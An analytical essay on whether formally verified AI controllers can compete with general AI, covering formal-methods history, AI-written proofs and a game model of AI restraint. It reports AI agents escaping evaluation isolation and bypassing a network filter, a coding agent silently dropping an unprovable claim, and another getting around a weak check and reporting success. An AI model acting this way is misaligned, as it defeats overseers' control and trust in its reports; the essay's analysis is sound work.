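Language models have entered regulated workplaces by a different route, through jobs where a person stands between the model and the equipment. At Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, staff search technical and regulatory documents with a generative AI system from the start-up Atomic Canyon. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, OATI software that uses generative AI to read and summarise equipment outage reports. The health provider Kaiser Permanente offers doctors at its 40 hospitals a tool from Abridge that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations with patients.

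None of these systems opens a valve, switches a line or sets a dose. No regulator is publicly known to have approved a general-purpose language model to do any of those things directly. Software that only gives advice usually needs much less approval. In the US, software that makes recommendations to a doctor is not legally a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for them.

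Human review also reduces the amount of evidence needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets one summary in 100 seriously wrong and the nurse who reads the summaries catches nine of every ten errors, so that one summary in 1,000 misleads the ward. By the rule of three, a hospital could support a limit at that level with about 3,000 cases in which no summary misled the ward. It might collect those in weeks, so a proof would add little.

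The danger is that the nurse will catch a smaller share of the model's errors. People stay alert when a model is wrong once in 100 cases, but may stop checking when it is wrong once in 10,000. If staff always follow a model's advice, it is close to being a controller, but without the evidence that regulators require of one. As on the grid, verified AI's most natural customers are those whose decisions come too fast or too often for anyone to check. That market is smaller than all regulated work, and language models are taking up much of the rest.

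### Two speeds

General AI is also improving much faster than regulators approve products. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This rise of about ninetyfold happened entirely while Avidyne's application for PilotEye was with the FAA.

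The same table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Even if task length doubled only every four months, it would grow about tenfold in the 400 days that the FDA took to clear the Omnipod 5 controller.

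In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, most of which involve software. The success rate is a larger problem for this comparison. A controller that works 50% or even 80% of the time is too unreliable for an insulin pump, and a longer time horizon does not show that rare failures are becoming rare enough.

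Regulators would also have to approve a general model before it could fly an aircraft or set a dose, so slow approval delays both competitors there. The difference in speed matters more in other work. While a supplier of verified controllers spends four years on one cockpit product, general AI can take over the surrounding work, such as planning, monitoring and writing conventional control code, and its suppliers can earn money from every release. Faster models may also help to find proofs, as ARIA expected when it changed its programme, but this is useful only if there is still demand for proofs.

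The EU has given unverified systems more time. The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date would apply to a battery controller that counts as a safety component of the electricity supply. Its buyer therefore has another 16 months without a duty under the Act that a proof could help to meet. If a general model's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow sixteenfold in that time.

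### The 2026 agent incidents

Events in 2026 also gave operators new reasons to distrust general AI. In July, agents in a hacking evaluation at OpenAI broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

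In September, an agent in a training run at OpenAI got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

None of these agents was running a power station or a hospital, though an operator could still reasonably conclude that a system able to break into other computers on its own should have no access to the controls. But a battery controller that receives five numbers and returns one cannot break into anything, verified or not. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence for choosing narrow controllers over general agents than for choosing proofs over tests.

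They do strengthen the case for proofs about the software that confines an agent. Rules about which files the agent may open and which networks it may reach can be stated precisely. ARIA is already funding projects in this area. A customer for these proofs has accepted general AI and wants stronger limits on what it can do.

The public response so far has mostly been to ask for outside scrutiny. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its published commitments do not mention proofs.

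Some insurers had started to protect themselves before the incidents. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An operator whose policy contains one might pay for a proof that persuaded its insurer to restore coverage, but no insurer has publicly offered to do so.

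## Did earlier verified software spread beyond its first regulated market?

Formally verified software has been in public service for almost 30 years. The programs described here have no learned component, but their makers also had to find out whether proofs get cheaper with experience and whether success in one regulated market wins customers in another. The proposed route to wider adoption of verified AI controllers depends on the answers to both questions. Proofs did get cheaper, but new customers were harder to win, and one of the more successful adopters was a company under no pressure from a safety regulator.

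### Paris Métro line 14

In 1977, work began in Paris on SACEM, a computer system to control train speeds on the RER A commuter line. The software ran to more than 60,000 lines, and before it entered service, RATP, the city's transport operator, became concerned about its safety. Engineers built a mathematical model of the finished code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that this modeling exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before the system opened in 1989.

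RATP decided to have its next system proved while it was being built. It chose the B method, developed by Jean-Raymond Abrial, a computer scientist who had helped to model SACEM. An engineer using B starts with an abstract model of what the software must guarantee, such as that two trains never occupy the same section of track. The engineer then adds detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version does only what the previous one allowed. A tool translates the final version into ordinary code. According to slides from Atelier B (2021), RATP, the French railways and a public research institute spent €3 million over five years strengthening the prototype tools that became the Atelier B toolset.

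Line 14 opened in October 1998 as the first driverless line in Paris. Engineers wrote the safety-critical third of its software with the B method, including the parts that stop the trains and open the doors. Nine years later, engineers used the same method for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. Abrial compares the two in *Formal Methods*.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code generated from B | 86,000 | 158,000 |
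| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proofs that needed a person | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months on those proofs | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The last row is an estimate, because Abrial assumed that an engineer completes 15 such proofs a day. On that basis, human proof effort per line of code fell by almost two-thirds because a tool did part of the refinement automatically. This supports the second link of the bet, that sales lower the cost of verification.

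In both projects, proofs replaced unit tests, as DO-333 now allows in aviation. *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel, 2021) reports that two engineers who used B on New York's Canarsie line judged it cheaper than conventional development once they included the cost of validation. The engineers had already invested in B, but metro operators in several countries kept buying systems built with it.

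*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody found a bug in the line 14 software after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in service. According to Leuschel, the software was still at version 1.0 in 2021. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, which maintains the B tools, but a serious fault on a driverless metro would be hard to hide.

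### B outside the metro

B did well in its first market. Alstom's train control product, built with B, runs on more than 100 metro lines and has about a quarter of the world market for radio-based train control. Leuschel (2024) notes in *Programming in B* that Siemens has adapted its line 14 product for many other lines, most recently line 4 in Paris. Leuschel earlier estimated B's share across all suppliers at about 30%, which leaves about 70% of the market without B, even though the European standard for railway software "highly recommends" formal methods at its two highest safety levels. Some of those suppliers use other formal methods.

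Outside railways, demand for B was unsteady. Makers of smartcard chips used it because the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, required formal methods from level 5+ upwards. A later version raised the threshold to level 6+, which reduced demand.

ClearSy also worked with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics to derive circuit designs from B models. The resulting chip passed its tests, but the models needed up to 190 rounds of revision by ClearSy's best people, and the technique was never adopted. A simplified version for car diagnostics at Peugeot and for military vehicles was eventually abandoned. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that the use of B has stayed within a narrow range of railway software since 1994.

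B did not cover all of the railway either. RATP considered it for interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes, but found the notation too unfamiliar to signalling engineers, and no supplier was using B for that purpose. Since 2010, RATP has translated suppliers' finished software into mathematical models and proved safety properties itself, so suppliers can keep their own methods. This is an unfavourable precedent for selling verified controllers, because a buyer that can do its own proofs need not prefer a supplier that provides them.

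### CompCert

The other two verified programs are components that many customers can use unchanged. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can put a bug into a correct program. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute INRIA, wrote CompCert for most of the C language and proved that the instructions it produces do what the original code says. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the compiler and proof came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 7% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at its lowest optimisation level, and 12% slower than at the next level.

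John Regehr and his colleagues then tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a section that Leroy had not verified and in the model of the processor, which the proof relied on. In six years of computing time, they found no wrong code produced by the verified middle section, whereas every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle section. This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of proofs, because the same test covered verified and unverified software.

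CompCert went on sale, and in 2017 work was under way to qualify it for aircraft. The engine maker MTU has since used it for software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants. CompCert therefore reached a second regulated market, where customers also pay for strict evidence. Most programmers have little reason to switch to it from GCC, which is free.

### seL4 and the helicopter

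seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which parts of the computer. Its developers, at a public research centre in Australia, completed the main proof on 29 July 2009, according to seL4's own history. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, puts the original kernel at 8,700 lines of C, of which it had verified 7,500. The proof took 200,000 lines, and the whole project, including research and new tools, took about 25 person-years. As the team proved more properties, the proof grew to about 480,000 lines.

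Fisher and colleagues explain why seL4 was so much harder to verify than CompCert. A compiler's specification fits in a sentence (the output must behave like the input), but a kernel's is long. A compiler also works in separate passes, which Leroy could prove correct one at a time, while the parts of a kernel depend on each other. The battery controller's specification is short like a compiler's, but its parts depend on each other like a kernel's, because they affect one another through the wires.

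The verified seL4 kernel was fast enough for practical use. Passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related unverified kernel. But seL4's proofs hold only if the processor works as documented. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let programs read memory they should not have had access to, and seL4's developers, like those of other kernels, had to add a workaround.

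The best test of seL4 came from HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. It first gave professional attackers six weeks with an unmodified quadcopter and other vehicles, and they took control of the quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software with methods that rule out common faults. After 16 months, the attackers could not break in, even with the full source code.

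In the next phase, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. seL4 divided the mission computer into two partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and the other for Linux and an unverified camera program. This time the attackers started with full administrator control of the Linux partition. During one quadcopter flight they destroyed the camera program, but they could not get out of their partition or disturb the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. The tests did not cover hardware faults or physical tampering.

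The division of labour is the most useful result for the bet. A small verified component confined Linux, so the researchers did not have to verify Linux itself, which would have been infeasible. Dalrymple's gatekeeper has the same structure, as do the projects on confining AI agents that ARIA took up when it turned to cybersecurity.

HACMS also had a strategy for spreading beyond its first market. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, and that companies would develop the skills to supply them and then reuse those skills for civilian products "like insulin pumps and pacemakers". Nine years later, no maker has publicly reported an insulin pump or pacemaker built this way. seL4 has had more success in cars, where the Chinese carmaker NIO has built part of its vehicle operating system on it.

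### Amazon's reasons

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, adopted formal methods without any safety regulator requiring it. Its engineers did so because testing could not find the faults that worried them, which appear only when many machines act in an unlucky order. Fisher and colleagues point out that an event that happens once in a million operations happens every second at Amazon's scale.

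Engineers at Amazon used model checking. They wrote a short mathematical model of a design, and a program explored every state that a small version of the system could reach. In 2014 they reported that one fault in the database service DynamoDB appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps, which no tester was likely to try. They also reported that new users of the method got useful results after two or three weeks of study. One engineer won over his colleagues by calling the method "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead of formal methods.

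Amazon's model checking is weaker than the proof of seL4 because it covers the design and not the code, and only for small versions of the system. It also doesn't cover the rest of a service. In October 2025, a timing fault in the software that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses disrupted many websites for hours. Amazon nevertheless kept using formal methods and now sells a related service that checks a language model's answers against formal rules drawn from a customer's policies.

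Intel had a similar motive. In 1994, it set aside $475 million, mostly to replace Pentium processors that had a flawed division circuit, and it later invested heavily in verifying its arithmetic circuits. Flaws in hardware cost more to fix than flaws in software. Both companies, like the US Air Force with its ground-avoidance system, bore much of the cost of their own failures.

Facebook went furthest in reducing the effort of verification. Its tool Infer checks a programmer's change in under ten minutes and can analyse millions of lines of code. Infer is widely used, but it proves only simple properties, such as the absence of certain memory errors, which is a much weaker guarantee than a full proof of correctness.

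### What carried over, and what engineers had to redo

Tools spread most easily. Alstom and other suppliers now use the B tools that RATP helped to pay for, and CompCert and seL4 are reusable components. Skills spread more slowly, though B projects showed that few people need to be experts. Lecomte and colleagues describe teams with one technical referee, usually with a PhD or similar experience, and ordinary software engineers who become productive after introductory courses and some months of support.

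Whether a formal model can be reused depends on how similar the next project is. In New York, reuse halved the effort of a second formal study of the subway's train control. But the Roissy shuttle's requirements came from an older airport shuttle in Chicago and caused problems that engineers discovered only while modelling. Leuschel advises reusing ideas rather than models, because a formal model is usually hard to adapt to another purpose.

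Some of the work also has to be repeated for every new line. Proven software can still cause an accident if someone enters the wrong position for a signal or the wrong slope for a stretch of track. Engineers once spent more than six months checking 100,000 such items by hand against 1,000 rules, while the data kept changing. ClearSy wrote the rules in B's mathematical notation, and a computer now does the check in minutes. The company has written more than 2,500 rules for metros, and expected to need another 2,500 for France's main lines, even though both are railways.

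A battery company would face much the same task. Each town's network has its own cables and limits, but many towns could share the rules for checking them. Experience with B suggests that a supplier could automate much of this work after a few installations, if network companies keep reasonably accurate records.

Acceptance of verified software hardly spread beyond railways. RATP's long experience helped to persuade metro operators and railway assessors elsewhere, but aviation and medicine have their own standards and officials. When ClearSy showed aircraft makers proven trains, they still objected that trains move in one dimension and planes in three.

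### Why firms decline

According to Lecomte and colleagues, industry takes up formal methods only if a standard requires them, a customer requires them, or they speed up a process at least tenfold. Their own work includes an example of each, in smartcards, the metro and the checking of track data respectively. Companies that refused to use formal methods told them they did not want to change how they develop products, did not recruit PhDs, or could not understand the results.

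Specialists most often blame the limited use of formal methods on engineers' lack of training. More than two-thirds of the 130 experts whom Hubert Garavel and two colleagues surveyed in 2020 gave this explanation. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods. But the survey's respondents know and like formal methods, so they may underrate the simpler explanation that many buyers get too little for their money. A survey of companies that decided against formal methods would be better evidence.

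Fisher and colleagues argue that verification delays a product, and that society has traditionally not held software makers responsible for the damage their bugs cause. They expect full proofs to remain too expensive for businesses such as web entertainment to adopt unless regulators, courts or insurers force them to. Legal liability would also help the makers of verified AI by giving more companies Intel's incentive to avoid faults.

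### What AI has changed

Writing proofs by hand is slow. Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years, compared with two to design and write it. Since late 2025, language models have begun to do much of the proof writing for real software. Proof-checkers catch any false steps in the models' proofs, as *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) points out.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes one such project in detail. Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had earlier proved that one stage of a compiler was correct, which took several months and about 5,300 lines. She then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to prove a related stage. It got stuck when she gave it a half-finished proof, but succeeded when she told it to use the earlier proof as a template. It produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, and almost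 none of the proof was written by hand. This was much faster, but Paraskevopoulou did not record how many hours she spent guiding and checking the work, so the figures don't establish whether it also saved money.

She also caught the model cheating on a claim about programs that run forever. It could not prove the claim, so it removed the difficult part, proved the rest and did not mention the change. She noticed only when a later theorem needed the missing part. The proof-checker could not have helped because it checks only whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is the one people wanted.

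*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers a whole operating system kernel, the small teaching system xv6. It reports a cost of under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. But the two researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words. Many were short instructions to finish a proof, but in others the researchers decided how to structure the argument. Their time probably cost far more than the subscriptions.

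Verification prices fall quickly when agents work without human help, but success is uneven. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write and prove complete code repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 27 repositories at its highest effort setting for $2,865, or $106 each. At medium effort it completed two, at $464 each. The share of individual specifications proved differed less, at 87% on the highest setting and 65% on medium, but a partial proof is of little use to a buyer who needs a whole program verified.

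Results on other tests depend heavily on the model. On *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of proofs about system software written in Rust, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-5 50%, without custom help. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 90% of the time. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model small enough to run on a company's own computers proved 51.67% of the seL4 theorems it was given, with up to 256 attempts at each. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent did better than systems built specially for proofs, so a company may not need to pay for a specialised system.

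Machines can also write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) generates them for about $0.62 and 28 minutes per program, and compares this with a parser for security certificates that took five months to specify and verify by hand. The average test program is presumably much simpler than that parser. Someone also needs to confirm that a generated specification matches what the user wants, which the $0.62 does not cover.

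*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes agents writing and proving a collection of security software, gives the most useful figure for a buyer. It estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. But some defects survived the proofs. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a function that derives encryption keys passed every proof with items in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. The paper therefore combines proofs with standard test data and trials against other software.

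### Code and cables

All of these savings concern code, which is available in full before verification starts, whereas a physical system has to be described first. The Canarsie project shows how the work divides, although its software was hand-written. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a mailing-list summary of published papers, engineers spent 28 person-months putting the software requirements into formal terms, and nine each on refining them into code, proving the result and testing it. If AI had eliminated the proof work, the project would have taken 46 person-months instead of 55. Eliminating the refinement work as well would have reduced it to 37.

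AI may also reduce the 28, since an agent can read a program and propose what it is meant to do. HASH's experience with medicine supply chains suggests that describing a physical system will be harder to automate. The battery company would save a lot on verifying its monitor and software, but much less on finding out how its neighbours use electricity.

### A foothold or a lasting niche

B is the closest match to the plan for verified controllers. It had a demanding first customer, a regulated market, an excellent safety record and falling costs, yet it did not spread beyond the railways. Its suppliers built a lasting business there. A similar result would be good for a company selling battery controllers but would do little to make verified AI a substitute for unverified general AI.

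seL4 gives the bet more support. It spread because many customers can use the same kernel, and because it makes unverified software safer to run instead of replacing it. A verified component that limits what an AI agent can do to a computer could spread for the same reasons. A controller for one town's batteries is less like seL4 than like the software for one metro line, since much of its value lies in how well it fits that place. Amazon and Intel point to yet another group of customers, companies that pay for their own failures whether or not a regulator is watching.

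Cheaper proofs could weaken the case for starting in a niche. The niche was partly meant to fund tools that would make verification affordable elsewhere, and AI companies are now producing much of that saving without it. A niche could still provide trust and experience in modelling physical systems, but in the history of the B method these transferred least between industries.

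## How much value must the niche yield to offset the alignment tax?

The niche may not need to yield any value if mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing disaster, as Dalrymple assumed, and the restrictions on it last no more than about 13 years. If the chance is 20% and the restrictions last ten years, safe systems would have to earn about half of what mainstream AI would. These figures come from a simplified version of a two-player game in an appendix to Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, on which he based his hope that the leading developers would agree to hold back. Verified controllers for grids, aircraft and insulin pumps would probably earn less than 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly take in now.

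### The game

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. A player that chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the "acute risk period" ends, when humanity can defend itself against rogue AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident. If there is an accident, both players get 0, whoever caused it.

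Dalrymple chose these numbers for the rest:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance that a lone safe player beats a mainstream rival | 5% |
| Loser's payoff if the winner used mainstream AI, as a share of the winner's | 10% |
| Loser's payoff if the winner used a safe design, as a share of the winner's | 99% |

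If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. The 99% reflects his plan to make safe designs an international project with shared benefits.

A safe player earns less than a mainstream one, but only for a while. Let $T$ be the number of years of restriction and $\alpha_0$ the share of mainstream AI's yearly value that safe designs still earn during them. Income from verified controllers would be part of $\alpha_0$. After $T$ years, the safe player earns the full amount. Money that arrives later counts for less, so each year's value is multiplied by another factor of $\gamma = 1/1.0533$, based on the main American interest rate when Dalrymple was writing. The share of mainstream AI's total value that the safe player keeps is then

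$$\alpha = \frac{\int_0^T \alpha_0\gamma^t\,dt + \int_T^\infty \gamma^t\,dt}{\int_0^\infty \gamma^t\,dt} = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T.$$

The second form follows because the first $T$ years contain a fraction $1-\gamma^T$ of all discounted value, and the years after them contain the remaining $\gamma^T$. Dalrymple's hoped-for outcome has $T = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 16.9\%$. Since $\gamma^{10}$ is 0.595,

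$$\alpha = 0.169 \times 0.405 + 0.595 \approx 0.66.$$

About nine-tenths of that 0.66 comes from the years after the restriction ends, and the niche and all other safe uses together contribute only 0.07.

The game's expected payoffs follow from these numbers:

| Player's own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

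The 0.51 is the expected payoff for a player who defects against a safe rival. The defector wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which contributes 0.475. In the other 5% of cases, the safe rival wins and shares the benefits, which adds about 0.03.

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two. If both players choose safe, switching to mainstream would lower a player's payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream, switching to safe would lower it from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* contrasts it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

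### How much the niche has to earn

Two small simplifications make the condition for mutual restraint easy to see. Suppose that a defector always wins the race and that safe designs never fail. A player who sticks to the agreement then gets $\alpha$. A defector gets 1 if mainstream AI doesn't cause an accident, which has probability $1-q$, where $q$ is the accident probability. Restraint is stable when $\alpha > 1-q$, and substituting the formula for $\alpha$ gives

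$$(1-\alpha_0)(1-\gamma^T) < q.$$

The left side is the alignment tax, the share of mainstream AI's value that the safe player gives up. In the outcome Dalrymple hopes for, this tax is 0.831 × 0.405, or about 34%. Restraint is worthwhile if the tax is smaller than the chance that mainstream AI ends in an accident. Using his full set of assumptions raises the required $\alpha$ by no more than one percentage point.

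The table gives the smallest $\alpha_0$ that satisfies the condition.

| Accident probability | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 8% | 23% | 31% |
| 20% | 13% | 51% | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| 10% | 56% | 75% | 82% | 85% | 86% |

At 50%, the required niche value stays at zero until $T$ reaches 13.3 years. At the ten years Dalrymple hoped for, neither player would gain by defecting even if the niche earned nothing.

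In the formula, $\alpha_0$ and $T$ each control one factor of the tax, so their relative importance depends on how far each can realistically move. Doubling $\alpha_0$ from 16.9% to 33.8% would cut the tax from 34% to 27%, but halving $T$ to five years would cut it to 19%. Shortening the restriction from ten years to nine cuts the tax as much as raising $\alpha_0$ from 16.9% to 23.4%. The accident probability $q$ has an even larger effect. With a ten-year restriction, once the condition binds, each 10-percentage-point fall in $q$ requires a rise of 25 percentage points in $\alpha_0$ to offset it.

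### The thesis's own thresholds

Dalrymple wrote that cooperation would become possible if the safe route took under 15 years and earned more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. At exactly those limits, $\alpha$ is 48.6%, slightly too low to satisfy the simplified condition. With $\alpha_0$ at 5%, the longest restriction that satisfies it is 14.4 years, a year longer than with no income.

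Dalrymple's chart of the same result plots $\alpha_0$ against $T$ and marks three regions. The accessible edition of his thesis contradicts itself in describing them. It says that the Stag Hunt region covers restrictions of 14 years or less and "50+%" economic competitiveness, yet it places a point at 13 years and 6% inside that region. The formula in the original PDF suggests that the percentages are values of $\alpha$, not $\alpha_0$. With Dalrymple's parameters, the game is a Stag Hunt when $\alpha$ is above about 51%. Between 28% and 51% it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players would do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. Below 28% it is a Deadlock, in which even mutual restraint is worse than a race. A player earning nothing during the restriction would cross those boundaries after about 13 and 25 years, close to the 14 and 25 in the description.

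On this reading, the three points on the chart are consistent. Dalrymple thought most people expected the safe route to take 30 years and earn 3%, which makes $\alpha$ 23%, a Deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, which makes $\alpha$ 54%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the shorter time, since changing only the years would raise $\alpha$ to 52%, while changing only the economic value would raise it to 26%, still a Deadlock. The demonstration in a niche market therefore mattered more as evidence that safe AI could arrive soon than for the money it would make.

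### Where income does help

Players may not enter an agreement even if it would be stable. In a Stag Hunt, a player who chooses safe when the rival does not ends up with 0.08, so the choice depends on trust. With Dalrymple's payoffs, choosing safe is the better bet only for a player who is at least 57% sure that the rival will do the same. That threshold would rise to 70% if safe designs earned nothing for ten years, and fall to 41% if they earned half of mainstream value. Lowering the threshold is the best argument for niche income in this game, though the niche must be very large to make much difference.

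Promising the loser a larger share of the prize would also help. If the loser of a mainstream race received 50% instead of 10%, the required confidence would fall from 57% to 41%, the same effect as a niche worth half of mainstream AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a related idea, in which developers commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits.

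With more players, each has to be more confident that every rival will comply. Suppose a player has five rivals who decide independently, and one defector is enough to spoil the agreement. If the payoffs are otherwise the same, the player has to be about 89% sure that each rival will comply. Certificates could help. Dalrymple wanted the programme's open tools to grow into a system in which rivals check the certificates of one another's AI systems. The certificates would show whether a rival's declared systems comply, but not whether the rival is also running a secret one.

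### The assumptions behind the 50%

Dalrymple chose 50% as the "minimally confident" accident probability rather than estimating it, arguing that someone with no information about two possible outcomes should treat them as equally likely. For a developer who believes the risk is 10% (the last row of the table), ten years of restraint is rational only if safe designs earn at least 75% of mainstream value, far more than any niche could provide. Ordinary safety research also weakens the case for restraint, because a lower risk from mainstream AI leaves less to gain by waiting.

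The discount rate matters almost as much. Dalrymple used 5.33% to reflect the preferences of large investors, but a company competing for market share may demand a higher return. At 10%, his hoped-for outcome gives $\alpha$ = 49%, and the agreement fails even with a 50% accident probability. The break-even rate is about 9.6%. A government that discounts the future at 1% would accept the agreement at an accident probability of 8%. The game therefore favours an agreement between governments more than one between firms.

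The formula also holds mainstream AI's profits constant from year to year. If they grew by 3% a year, ten years without profits would cost 20% of total value, not 40%, because more of the value would come after those ten years. This helps the case for waiting only if the safe player can still claim a full share of the later profits, which a company that has lost its customers and staff might not be able to do.

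The most important assumption is that the restriction ends. If humanity's defences never became good enough to release unrestricted AI, $T$ would be infinite and $\alpha$ would equal $\alpha_0$. Safe designs would then have to earn at least half of mainstream AI's value at Dalrymple's accident probability, and at least 80% if that probability were 20%. Dalrymple expected to build those defences with safe AI, but nothing in the game shows that 10 or 15 years would be enough.

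By contrast, the result depends little on the 0.6% failure rate for safe designs. With his other numbers unchanged, restraint remains stable unless safe designs fail more than about 24% of the time. So doubts about world models, though serious for an insulin pump, only slightly weaken this part of the argument.

### Races in other models

Players in Dalrymple's model choose once between two fixed options. In other models, players decide how much safety to give up, which changes how income from a niche enters the calculation.

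*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in capability and choose a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability $s$. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much the teams mind losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

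With two teams that know each other's capability, the effect is easy to calculate. Let the leader be ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can accept defeat and expect $(1-e)s$, or cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, win, and expect about $s-\Delta$. The rival has no reason to cut corners as long as

$$(1-e)\,s \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

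If the lead is 0.2 and losing is as bad as disaster ($e = 1$), the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If losing is half as bad as disaster, the leader can double its safety to 0.4. With no lead, it can't keep any safety. In this model, the alignment tax uses up a team's lead, so money from batteries or cockpits helps only if it buys a bigger lead. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that extra teams and extra enmity can raise the danger, especially where risk-taking counts for more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the other teams can raise it too. That is a reason for an agreement built on certificates to let rivals check one another's compliance without revealing who is ahead.

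Giving the money to the trailing team could even make matters worse by narrowing the lead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Subsidies that bring rivals closer together are harmful if safety greatly reduces performance, because both rivals then neglect safety, but close rivals stay safe if the reduction is small. Falling proof costs would help make it small, but only for tasks that someone can specify.

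*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed recent model. In it, three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Under a common rule on how much research each may do, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative. The gap between racing and a common rule remains when he tries other values, but the share of it that each cause explains varies.

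Gan's model separates the burden of safety research from the burden of going slowly. Racing labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety. Raising that to 25% for every lab would be a heavy alignment tax, yet it would cut the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. Most of the benefit of the common rule comes from the extra time, so Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to reduce risk somewhat through its audits without slowing the race. Adding proofs to such audits would have the same limit.

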